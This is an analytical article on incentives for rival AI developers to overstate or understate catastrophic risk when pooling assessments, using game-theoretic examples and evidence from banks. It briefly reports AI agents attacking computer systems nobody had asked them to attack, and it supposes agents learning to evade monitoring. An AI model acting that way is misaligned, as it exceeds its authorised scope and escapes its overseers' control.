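# Incentives to misreport risk when competing AI developers pool their assessments

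## Pooled risk assessments and the incentive to misreport

In a pooled risk assessment, several organisations combine what they know to judge a danger. In frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), the organisations are competing developers, and the danger is that a model causes mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale (catastrophic risk). The developers' arrangement for combining their knowledge is called a pool, and what each developer submits to it is a report. Pools are most useful before a step that is hard to reverse, such as releasing a new model. But the joint assessment can delay a developer's own product or a competitor's, so each participant has a reason to report a risk as lower or higher than it believes it is.

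How easily a developer can misreport risk without being caught depends a good deal on what it submits to the pool. It might submit a probability, such as a 6% chance that a release leads to a catastrophe. It might submit a finding, such as that its model gave a novice usable help with a pathogen, or that a safeguard failed under a certain attack. Or it might submit raw evidence, such as test transcripts, logs or access to the model itself. Probabilities from different firms can go straight into a formula, but they are very hard to check. Others can't tell whether a developer that reported 6% privately believed 9%, and a release that causes no catastrophe is consistent with either estimate. Raw evidence is bulky and commercially sensitive, and someone still has to turn it into a decision, but other people can rerun a test. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, used raw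 evidence in its Frontier Risk Report.

After developers pool their risk assessments, they may decide what to do as a group, by vote or by formula. They may instead send their reports to an outside body or a government agency that decides for them, or each may read the joint assessment and act as it likes. A fixed formula prevents anyone from changing the rule after the reports come in, but it also lets each developer work out beforehand which report would produce the result it wants. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, used a formula of this sort to average banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, and banks with money at stake manipulated it.

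### Why rivals would pool at all

Developers that don't pool their assessments act on private estimates of risk, which contain errors. If any one of them can release a dangerous kind of model, the developer with the most over-optimistic estimate will go ahead. This can happen even when every developer is careful and public-spirited. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

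Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release carries a true risk of 6% and that every developer will hold back if it thinks the risk is above 5%. Each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. A single developer then has about a 31% chance of estimating below 5% and releasing by mistake. If three such developers each decide alone, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67%. If they average their estimates and abide by the result, the standard deviation of the error falls by a factor of √3 and the chance of a mistaken release drops to about 19%.

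That calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling because it treats the errors as independent. Developers who rely on the same benchmarks and outside evaluators will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. The calculation also assumes that developers report honestly, and the main problem with pooling is that they may not.

Developers also have a commercial reason to pool, since one that delays by itself loses ground to those that don't. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without costing them their commercial advantage. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and adds that similar, milder incidents have happened across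 the industry, including at Anthropic. If models from different companies fail in similar ways, a rival's test results are evidence about a developer's own model.

### What exists in late 2026

None of the main arrangements between rival developers combines their estimates of risk. The most established is the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement for sharing information about threats and weaknesses. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the forum, an industry body, in 2023.

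All of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning who might try to steal or manipulate a model and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously. Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays among the members. The announcement describes the scope as deliberately narrow, and the Forum spent the preceding year working out legal protections with the firms' lawyers.

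Members of the Frontier Model Forum do seem to use its information-sharing arrangement. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the exchange has informed guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses in biology and computer security. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership next. The update doesn't say how much the firms shared or which firms supplied it, so an outsider cannot tell whether some members contribute much less than they receive. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, which lists an issue brief from May 2026, gives the same categories of shared information as the original announcement.

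Capabilities of concern are the closest of these to a risk estimate. A member might tell the others that its newest model can do something alarming, but that is several steps short of a probability that its release ends in catastrophe, and no joint decision under the agreement depends on it. Similarly, when one firm passes a jailbreak to another, the recipient can test it and patch its own model, and nobody's release has to wait on the outcome. A member therefore has little to gain by inventing or inflating such a report. It may well gain by withholding one that would expose an embarrassing flaw or show competitors how far its next model has come.

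On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He concedes that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and will need government support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

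These statements express a shared preference about speed. They contain no joint estimate for any particular model, and nobody agreed to let a competitor's estimate hold up a release. Amodei did publish his own opinion that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His forecast drew the kind of suspicion that any pool would face, that developers exaggerate a danger to influence what others do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their warnings were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

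Some of the plan has since gone ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments. On 29 September six AI companies also signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of it as "police yourselves". Each company arranges these checks on its own conduct and can carry them out without telling its rivals anything.

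The body most likely to become a real pool of risk assessments does not exist yet. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

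The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, adds that the working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre, CAISI. Membership was also undecided. The planners expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors. The Authority does not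 appear to have launched by early December 2026.

The reported plan does not call for members to combine their risk estimates. Common testing standards would be useful groundwork for that, because they would make companies' findings easier to compare. But if the Authority ever took on the powers Hassabis described, it would have to judge how dangerous a model was before holding it back, and the people who know most about a model's dangers are employed by its developer.

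### An example with three developers

There is no working pool of risk estimates to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Developer A wants to release a new model. Developers B and C compete with A and have built similar systems, so they know something about the dangers. The three have agreed that each will report a probability that the release leads to a catastrophe, and that A will delay if the mean of the reports exceeds 5%.

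| Developer | Honest estimate of catastrophe | Value of the release to that developer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | +$400 million |
| B | 4% | −$150 million |
| C | 7% | −$200 million |

The last column shows each developer's stake, what it gains or loses from the decision that the pool informs, with delay counted as zero. The figures include each developer's own share of any harm, so A expects to gain $400 million from the release even after counting what a catastrophe would cost A. The column's total makes the release look $50 million better than a delay, but only because it excludes harm to the public.

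Honest reports give a mean of (6 + 4 + 7) / 3 = 5.67%, and A has to delay. If A instead reports 3.9%, the mean falls to 4.97%, the release goes ahead, and A is $400 million better off. The three developers' beliefs have not changed, so the group has taken a risk that it had agreed not to take.

A's report is an example of shading, which means reporting a risk as lower or higher than one believes it to be in order to change what others do. A developer that sincerely believes the risk is 3.9% has not shaded its report, even if the estimate turns out to be badly wrong. Shading works here because A has private information, which is knowledge about a risk that one developer holds and the others cannot see. A has watched its own model through months of testing that B and C did not see, so they can't easily tell whether 3.9% is out of line with what A saw. Private information is also the reason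 to have a pool, since developers who all knew the same things would have nothing to learn from each other's reports.

B is the most optimistic developer, putting the risk at 4%, yet it would prefer a delay. A thinks the risk is higher but wants to release because of its stake. A developer's sincere opinion about risk can therefore be a poor guide to the answer it wants from the pool.

A can get its way only because it is pivotal, meaning that its report changes the joint decision. B's and C's reports add up to 11%, and the group delays when the total passes 15%, so it will delay only if A reports more than 4%. If C's honest estimate were 12%, the mean would be 5.33% even if A reported zero, and A would gain nothing by underreporting. In practice, A would not know the other reports in advance. It would have to guess whether it was pivotal, and a cautious liar would probably report well below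 3.9% to leave a margin.

A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice under it. Averaging the reports and comparing the mean with 5% is not incentive compatible, as A's $400 million shows. It is easy to find an incentive-compatible rule that ignores the reports, such as delaying every release by three months. Nobody has a reason to lie under that rule, but the reports are pointless. It is harder to find a rule that uses what the developers know and still gives them no reason to misreport it.

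B and C can also change their reports. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing its own alone. Three honest reports are not an equilibrium here, because A gains by switching to 3.9%. If A does so while B and C remain honest, that is not an equilibrium either, because B could gain by raising its report from 4% to 4.2%. This would lift the mean to 5.03%, bring back the delay and save B $150 million. B would then be overstating a risk that it sincerely considers acceptable to cancel A's understatement, and A would have reason to lower its report further.

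## Predicting which way each developer will misreport

To predict whether a developer will overstate or understate a risk, it helps to ask whose actions its report will change and what else the report will reveal about the developer. The developer's sincere estimate of the risk is a poor guide.

The question about actions covers everyone who might behave differently after reading the report, such as the pool, a regulator, or a rival deciding whether to hurry its next model. The reporter's expected gain or loss from each change is the change's value to the reporter multiplied by the chance that the report causes it. If A sees a 40% chance that a low report will turn a delay into a release, its $400 million stake gives it an expected gain of $160 million from understating the risk.

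A developer that would otherwise exaggerate a rival's risk may keep quiet if the report would also reveal a flaw in its own model. Suppose B finds that A's model will help with a cyberattack if a user phrases the request in a certain way. B thinks that describing the flaw in alarming terms would give it a 30% chance of winning a delay worth $150 million to it, an expected gain of $45 million. But B's own model has the same flaw, and B will probably keep quiet because disclosure would cost it $60 million in repairs and lost customers.

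### Three kinds of report

| Subject of the report | Whose actions it changes | What else it reveals | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's own model | Anyone who can delay that model | Product flaws, and sometimes impressive abilities | Down |
| A rival's model | Anyone who can delay the rival | Similar flaws in the reporter's own model | Up |
| A hazard common to all | Everyone, including the reporter | How far the reporter's research has got | Down if the reporter is about to release, up if it is behind |

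The direction of misreporting is hardest to predict for hazards that all developers share. Suppose several companies' agents are learning to evade monitoring, and the pool is considering a three-month halt to all releases. A developer with a model ready to launch would lose three months of sales, while one whose next model is six months away would lose little and gain time to catch up. Describing what a very large model can do may also reveal to rivals that the developer has trained one.

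If all three developers have launches ready, they will all report less risk than they estimate. With honest estimates of 6%, 4% and 7%, each has to subtract only one percentage point to bring the mean down from 5.67% to 4.67%, which is below the 5% limit.

### When opposite biases cancel

In the original example, only A has a model to release, so A understates its 6%, while B, whose honest 4% is below the limit, overstates to get a delay. Suppose B reports 10% and C reports its honest 7%. Those two reports total 17%, above the 15% that triggers a delay, so A can't secure the release whatever it reports. This is an equilibrium because A can't change the result, and B and C have the result they want. A might report its honest 6% because it has nothing to gain by lying, but that wouldn't be evidence that A will be honest when its report matters.

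If A reports zero in frustration, the mean is 5.67%, the same as with three honest reports, because A has understated its estimate by six points and B has overstated its estimate by six. If their honest estimates were instead 3% for A and 1% for B, the honest mean would be 3.67%, low enough for a release. But A and B would have the same stakes as before, so they may well still report zero and 10%, and the group would then delay a release that its rule should allow.

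Opposite biases therefore cancel reliably only if they are equal in size and stay the same whatever the developers believe. Neither condition is likely to hold, because the stakes and the number of rivals on each side differ from release to release. Developers also have more room to exaggerate a small risk than to understate it. A can lower its report by at most six percentage points, while B could raise its own by 96. Averaging small probabilities therefore favours whoever wants a delay, unless the pool caps the reports or gives extreme ones less weight.

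### Motives on each side

The most direct reason to understate risk is to avoid a delay, but there are others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how customers, liability law and regulation can all reward a company for making a safe product. Customers pay less for a product they know is risky, and people it harms may sue. The same pressures punish a company for admitting to a risk, and when outsiders cannot check its claims, the company can spend less by only appearing safe. A high estimate on file could also help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger. Investors worry too that admitting a risk may delay revenue and attract new rules.

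Fear of losing customers is perhaps a weaker motive to understate risk than it sounds. Chief executives have warned publicly about catastrophe without obviously losing business. A finding that a particular product gives dangerous help is more likely to put buyers off.

The main reason to overstate risk is to slow a rival. A large developer may also hope that its warnings will lead to rules that smaller firms can't afford. If compulsory testing cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion could easily pay, while a start-up with revenue of $30 million might have to close. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

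But a call for regulation isn't by itself good evidence of exaggeration. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, a firm may sincerely want common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals (UChicago Harris, 2026). To judge a company's motive, it helps to ask whether the rule it proposes would slow it down.

Developers can also overstate the danger of their own models, since a warning such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview is also a claim about how capable the model is. Overstating is most attractive when the warning won't cause a delay. The same company might therefore sound alarmed about AI in a public essay but reassuring about its next model when reporting to a pool that could delay it.

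### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some of a developer's stake may come from its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks from its models, was updated in April 2025. OpenAI wrote then that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to these risks.

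Anthropic's policy has moved away from a promise to be kept regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

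A clause like OpenAI's gives a developer another reason to want alarming reports about its rivals. Suppose B has such a clause, and looser safeguards would save it $50 million on its next launch. If the pool finds that A has released a high-risk system with weak safeguards, B has grounds to loosen its own. B would then gain from an alarming report about A even if it could do nothing to stop A's release. A has an extra reason to understate its risk, because an honest account of its weak safeguards could cut its rivals' costs. If C has a similar clause, it might cite B's looser safeguards as grounds to loosen its own.

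OpenAI's four conditions, especially the duty to announce the change, make this harder to exploit. But the company would need evidence that the risk landscape had changed, and a finding by a pool of its competitors would be an obvious thing to cite. That makes influencing the finding more valuable.

### When a developer's own losses are enough

A catastrophe would hurt developers too, and a developer with enough to lose would not want to release a dangerous model. The $400 million stake in the example already accounts for this possible loss. It could be $700 million in commercial gains minus an expected loss of $300 million, from a 6% chance that A loses $5 billion in a catastrophe. A would then accept any risk up to 700/5,000, or 14%, but the pool's limit is 5%, so A has a reason to understate whenever its honest estimate is between 5% and 14%.

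| Cost of a catastrophe to A | Highest risk A would accept | Estimates at which A disagrees with the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 14% | 5% to 14%: A wants to release |
| $11.7 billion | 6% | 5% to 6%: A wants to release |
| $14 billion | 5% | None |
| $35 billion | 2% | 2% to 5%: A wants to delay |

If a catastrophe would cost A more than $11.7 billion, A doesn't gain by understating a 6% risk. At $14 billion, A wants the same limit as the pool. Above $14 billion, A is more cautious than the pool and has a reason to overstate the risk, so larger losses don't always make reports more honest. Even at $14 billion, A might exaggerate if it trusted its own estimate more than the others', because the average gives that estimate only a third of the weight.

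If a delay removes the whole 6% risk, as the table assumes, leading developers seem to have enough to lose to prefer waiting, since they are worth far more than $14 billion. But if rivals are about to release similar models, or A will release the same one a few months later, a delay might lower the risk only from 6% to 5.9%. A would then prefer to wait only if a catastrophe would cost it more than $700 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so for many developers no catastrophe would be costly enough.

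In the model that UChicago Harris describes, firms keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative. The catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a similar race. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by 0.083. On their own, impatience and bearing only part of the harm would lead labs to pass up a reduction of just 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the prize for winning, but that share depends on the assumed strength of the prize incentive,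 which Gan set so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. Still, the result shows how a developer could face a large share of the harm and have a strong reason to get its release approved.

Shared danger restrains firms better when it is severe. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose profits both end if a disaster occurs. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. At intermediate levels either can be an equilibrium, and when the hazard is high only restraint is. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other responds. A pool is likely to have the most difficulty with moderate risks that are too high for the public but not high enough to make the developer hold back.

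There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Neither raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' predictions. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though less consistently.

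The experiment is indirect evidence about pools, because participants did not report risks and one participant's setback could not harm the others. It suggests considering a developer's place in the race when estimating its stake. A developer that has just seen a rival release a risky model may care more about its own next release than its usual caution would suggest.

### Why rival firms lie about their costs

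Economists have studied a similar problem, in which competing firms tell each other their production costs. Amir Ziv showed in 1993 that firms will misreport if nobody can check what they say. Goltsman and Pavlov (2012), in *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*, explain and extend his argument. In the model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision. A firm that expects its rival to produce a lot will cut its own output to avoid oversupplying the market. Because a low-cost firm is expected to produce a lot, every firm wants to announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost is.

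In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, the price is 3 minus the two firms' total output, and each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2. Suppose neither can make more than 0.8 units. A low-cost firm always makes the full 0.8. Two high-cost firms that are honest with each other each make a third of a unit and earn a profit of 0.11. If one of them pretends to have low costs, the other expects it to make 0.8 and cuts its own output to 0.1. The liar can then make 0.45 units and earn 0.20. If the rival has low costs, the lie makes no difference. A high-cost firm therefore can't lose by lying and may nearly double its profit.

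Both firms would be better off, on average, if they could commit to telling the truth, but their shared interest in good information doesn't make either of them honest once it knows its own cost. An AI developer could similarly tell rivals that its next model is almost ready and needs few further safeguards, hoping that one of them will shelve a competing launch. It would be understating a risk to influence its competitors, even if no regulator or pool could delay its own launch.

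Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a neutral go-between can sometimes get firms to report honestly. Each firm reports its cost privately, and the go-between makes an announcement only if both costs are high. A high-cost firm that lies can still get its rival to produce less, but it no longer learns the rival's cost, so it has to guess how much to produce. With the 0.8 limit, honesty is more profitable if the rival has at least about a 75% chance of being a low-cost firm. A pool could do the same by making what each developer learns depend on what it reports, provided that the developers value the information enough.

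### Evidence from banks

Banks provide the closest real-world evidence on the size of the problem. International rules let large banks use their own risk models to help determine how much capital (funding from shareholders that can absorb losses) they must hold. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, much as a developer that reports less risk may avoid a delay.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reported a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If that figure is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times in a quarter with 63 trading days, however risky the bank's trading is. The average over 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, close to the expected rate. But when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at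 the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times during that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%.

The banks that were short of capital may simply have had bad models, especially in the financial crisis. To account for this, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. They also used a rule under which a bank with five or more failures in a year faces extra scrutiny and may have to hold more capital. A bank already heading past that line has less to lose from further failures. Among banks close to the line, those heading past it averaged 2.48 failures in the next quarter, against 0.50 for those expected to stay below it. Only 24 observations in the whole study fell into the group just past the line,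 so this comparison is suggestive at best. The link with low capital was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared what different banks reported about the same loan at the same time. Their data, from 2010 to 2013, cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans with several lenders. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached about one percentage point. The bias was greater for large loans and for privately held borrowers, which outsiders know less about. The probabilities reported by banks with little capital also explained the interest rates they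 charged less well, which suggests that these banks left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of the estimates.

The German evidence comes closest to a direct test of the incentive. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the fact that banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages from 2007. At any given time, a bank's estimate of a borrower's default risk affected the capital it needed for some loans but not others. For the same borrower in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22% to 29% lower when it counted towards capital requirements. Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, so the banks don't seem to have thought them safer. Replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

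Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a bank's risk estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The understatement was worse for loans made after the reform, and they think the new incentives damaged the models themselves. Assessments in an AI pool could be shaded in a similar way. A developer might choose tests that its model is likely to pass, or stop testing once the results look good. Its report could then understate the risk even if the employee who signs it sincerely believes the number.

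The studies are good evidence that organisations understate their own risks when reporting a high number is expensive, especially when they are under pressure. They don't show how far a developer would overstate a rival's risk, since the banks were reporting on their own trading and loans. A pool also shouldn't treat 20% or 30% as an upper limit, because a bank that underreports its trading risk may be found out within a few months, while a developer that understates the chance of a catastrophe probably won't be.

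## Judging how much unbacked statements can convey

Developers may learn something from a rival's report that they can't check, even if they know the rival has a reason to distort it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can verify it and making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. A reported probability of catastrophe is cheap talk unless it is backed by evidence or a penalty for misreporting. How much it conveys depends mainly on how far the developer and the pool disagree about what to do.

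*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender who knows something relevant to a decision sends a message to a receiver, who then decides. The receiver knows the direction and size of the sender's bias and interprets the message accordingly. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

### A developer that wants five days fewer

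Suppose the danger of a release is scored from 0 to 1, every score is equally likely, and only the developer knows the score. The pool can delay the release by up to 100 days and wants a delay of 100 days times the score, so it wants 60 days for a score of 0.60. The developer would bear some of the harm from a bad release, so it also wants a longer delay for a more dangerous model. But it always wants five days fewer than the pool, which is a bias of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one it wants.

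The pool can't rely on exact reports here. If it believed every report, a developer with a score of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get the 55 days it wants. If the pool expected this and added five days back, the developer would report 0.50, the pool would have to add ten, and no correction would end the cycle.

Coarse reports can survive, because the available lies are too big to be attractive:

| Report | Scores it covers | Pool's response | Share of releases |
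|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 27 days | 53% |
| Medium | 0.533 to 0.867 | 70 days | 33% |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 93 days | 13% |

The pool learns only the range, so it chooses the delay that suits the middle of that range. A developer with a score of 0.60 still wants 55 days. It reports "medium" because that gets it 15 days too many, while "low" would get it 28 days too few.

The widths of the ranges follow from the fact that a developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise developers just beside it would switch. The lower report leads to a delay half the lower range's width below the boundary, and the higher report leads to one half the upper range's width above it. Because the developer's ideal delay is five days below the boundary, the two delays are equally bad for it only if the lower range is wider by 20 days,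 or four times the bias. Three ranges of about 13, 33 and 53 days fit into 100 days. A fourth would not fit, because even if the narrowest range had no width, the others would need 20, 40 and 60 days, for a total of 120.

The pool therefore learns little from a "low" report and much more from a "high" one. A developer reports "low" for over half of all releases, and the score could then be anywhere from 0 (no danger) to 0.53. A "high" report narrows the score to a range 0.13 wide. If a rival instead wants five days more than the pool does, the ranges are reversed and its "low" report is the more informative one.

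Even so, the three reports are well worth having. A pool with no information would order 50 days every time and miss the right delay by a typical (root-mean-square) 29 days. With the reports, the typical error is 13 days. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give formulas for this version of the model, from which one can work out what happens at other levels of bias:

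| Days fewer the developer wants | Most reports possible | Scores covered by the most reassuring report | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 6 days |
| 5 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 13 days |
| 10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 18 days |
| 20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 25 days |
| 25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 29 days |

All information is lost once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale. With two possible reports, the reassuring range has to be wider than the alarming one by four times the bias. When the bias is a quarter of the scale, that difference equals the whole scale, so the alarming range has no width.

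These figures are upper limits for a self-interested sender. As Jain and Roy note, babbling is always an equilibrium too. The sender's messages are then unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them, so neither has a reason to change. Both would do better in the most detailed equilibrium, but they might never reach it. Senders can also exceed the limit by being more honest than their interests require, as people often are in laboratory versions of the game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for language models, measures this extra honesty against the most detailed equilibrium.

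A developer's bias can change from month to month, and so can how much its unbacked statements convey. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build, and is more eager to expand when demand is strong. The manager can credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after a forecast of weak demand, but can make none after a forecast of strong demand. Similarly, a developer's assurances probably convey least when it has the most to gain from an early launch.

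*Noisy talk* shows that, for almost every level of bias in this version of the model, a small chance that messages are garbled can leave the parties better off. The receiver reacts less sharply to a message that might be an error, so the sender risks less by being informative. However, a safety body seems unlikely to garble warnings deliberately.

### When the decision is yes or no

The model assumes, fairly generously, that developers want more caution when the danger is greater. In the earlier three-developer example, A wants to release at any risk up to 14%, while the pool's limit is 5%. If only A could speak, the most it could credibly convey would be whether the risk was above 14%, the point at which it starts to prefer delay. Suppose the pool thinks that risks below 14% average 3%. It can then release when A reports a risk below 14%, though some of those releases will carry a risk above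 5%. If the pool thinks they average 7%, it will delay whatever A reports.

B's unbacked statements are less informative. If B gains from a delay however safe A's model is, it will always choose the most alarming words available, so the pool's members can learn nothing from those words without evidence.

### Consulting developers with opposite interests

A pool that hears from several developers can sometimes use one's bias against another's. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. With opposite biases and a chance for rebuttal, the decision maker may learn everything the experts know. On this account, a pool gains more by hearing from A and a competitor that wants A delayed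 than from A and another developer with its own launch to protect.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) found that two experts can usually reveal everything they know, however large their biases, if the decision has more than one part. Suppose the pool must choose both the length of a delay and the strictness of a model's cyber safeguards. A wants a shorter delay but agrees with the pool about safeguards. B wants stricter safeguards, which it already has and A would have to pay for, but agrees with the pool about the delay. The pool can ask A about the safeguards and B about the delay, and neither has a reason to lie. If A wanted both a shorter delay and weaker safeguards, the pool could still ask A about the balance between the two. The method fails only if A's and B's biases lie along the same line, as when both care only about the delay.

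This result requires experts who know the truth about both parts of the decision. It is also weaker when the answer to one question gives away the answer to another. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that this restricts what experts will reveal. For example, dangerous abilities in biology and hacking may both grow with a model's general ability. If A admits that its model needs strict cyber safeguards, the pool may infer that the model also needs a long delay, so A will understate the safeguards needed.

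When a decision has only one part, two perfectly informed experts can still keep each other honest if a mismatch between their reports leads to an outcome that both dislike. Battaglini's 1999 draft shows that this arrangement fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert makes a mistake. Once honest experts sometimes disagree, a mismatch no longer proves that anyone lied, and the decision maker will want to make the best use of both reports instead of punishing the experts.

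AI developers often disagree honestly, so a false report can be hard to tell from an honest one. In the three-developer example, A's false report of 3.9% is barely below B's honest estimate. Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, found that full revelation is never possible when each expert has different, noisy information. Little information is lost if the experts' information is very precise, or if there are a great many experts, even if their biases are similar. A pool of frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen members, and none of them knows the chance of a catastrophe precisely.

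*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) is more optimistic. It divides the possible answers into numbered cells. One expert reports the first digit of the correct cell's number and the other reports the second. Cells that share a digit are far apart, so a lie about one digit produces an answer so wrong that even the liar dislikes it. This works if the range of possible answers is large compared with the experts' biases and each expert is very likely to know the exact truth. If every expert's information is slightly off, the paper's constructions need a neutral mediator or a second round of talk, and further conditions must hold. Developers' commercial stakes are probably too large for this to be a practical design, but the scheme suggests asking developers for separate pieces of an answer, none of which is much use on its own for steering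 the decision.

### Discussion before a unanimous vote

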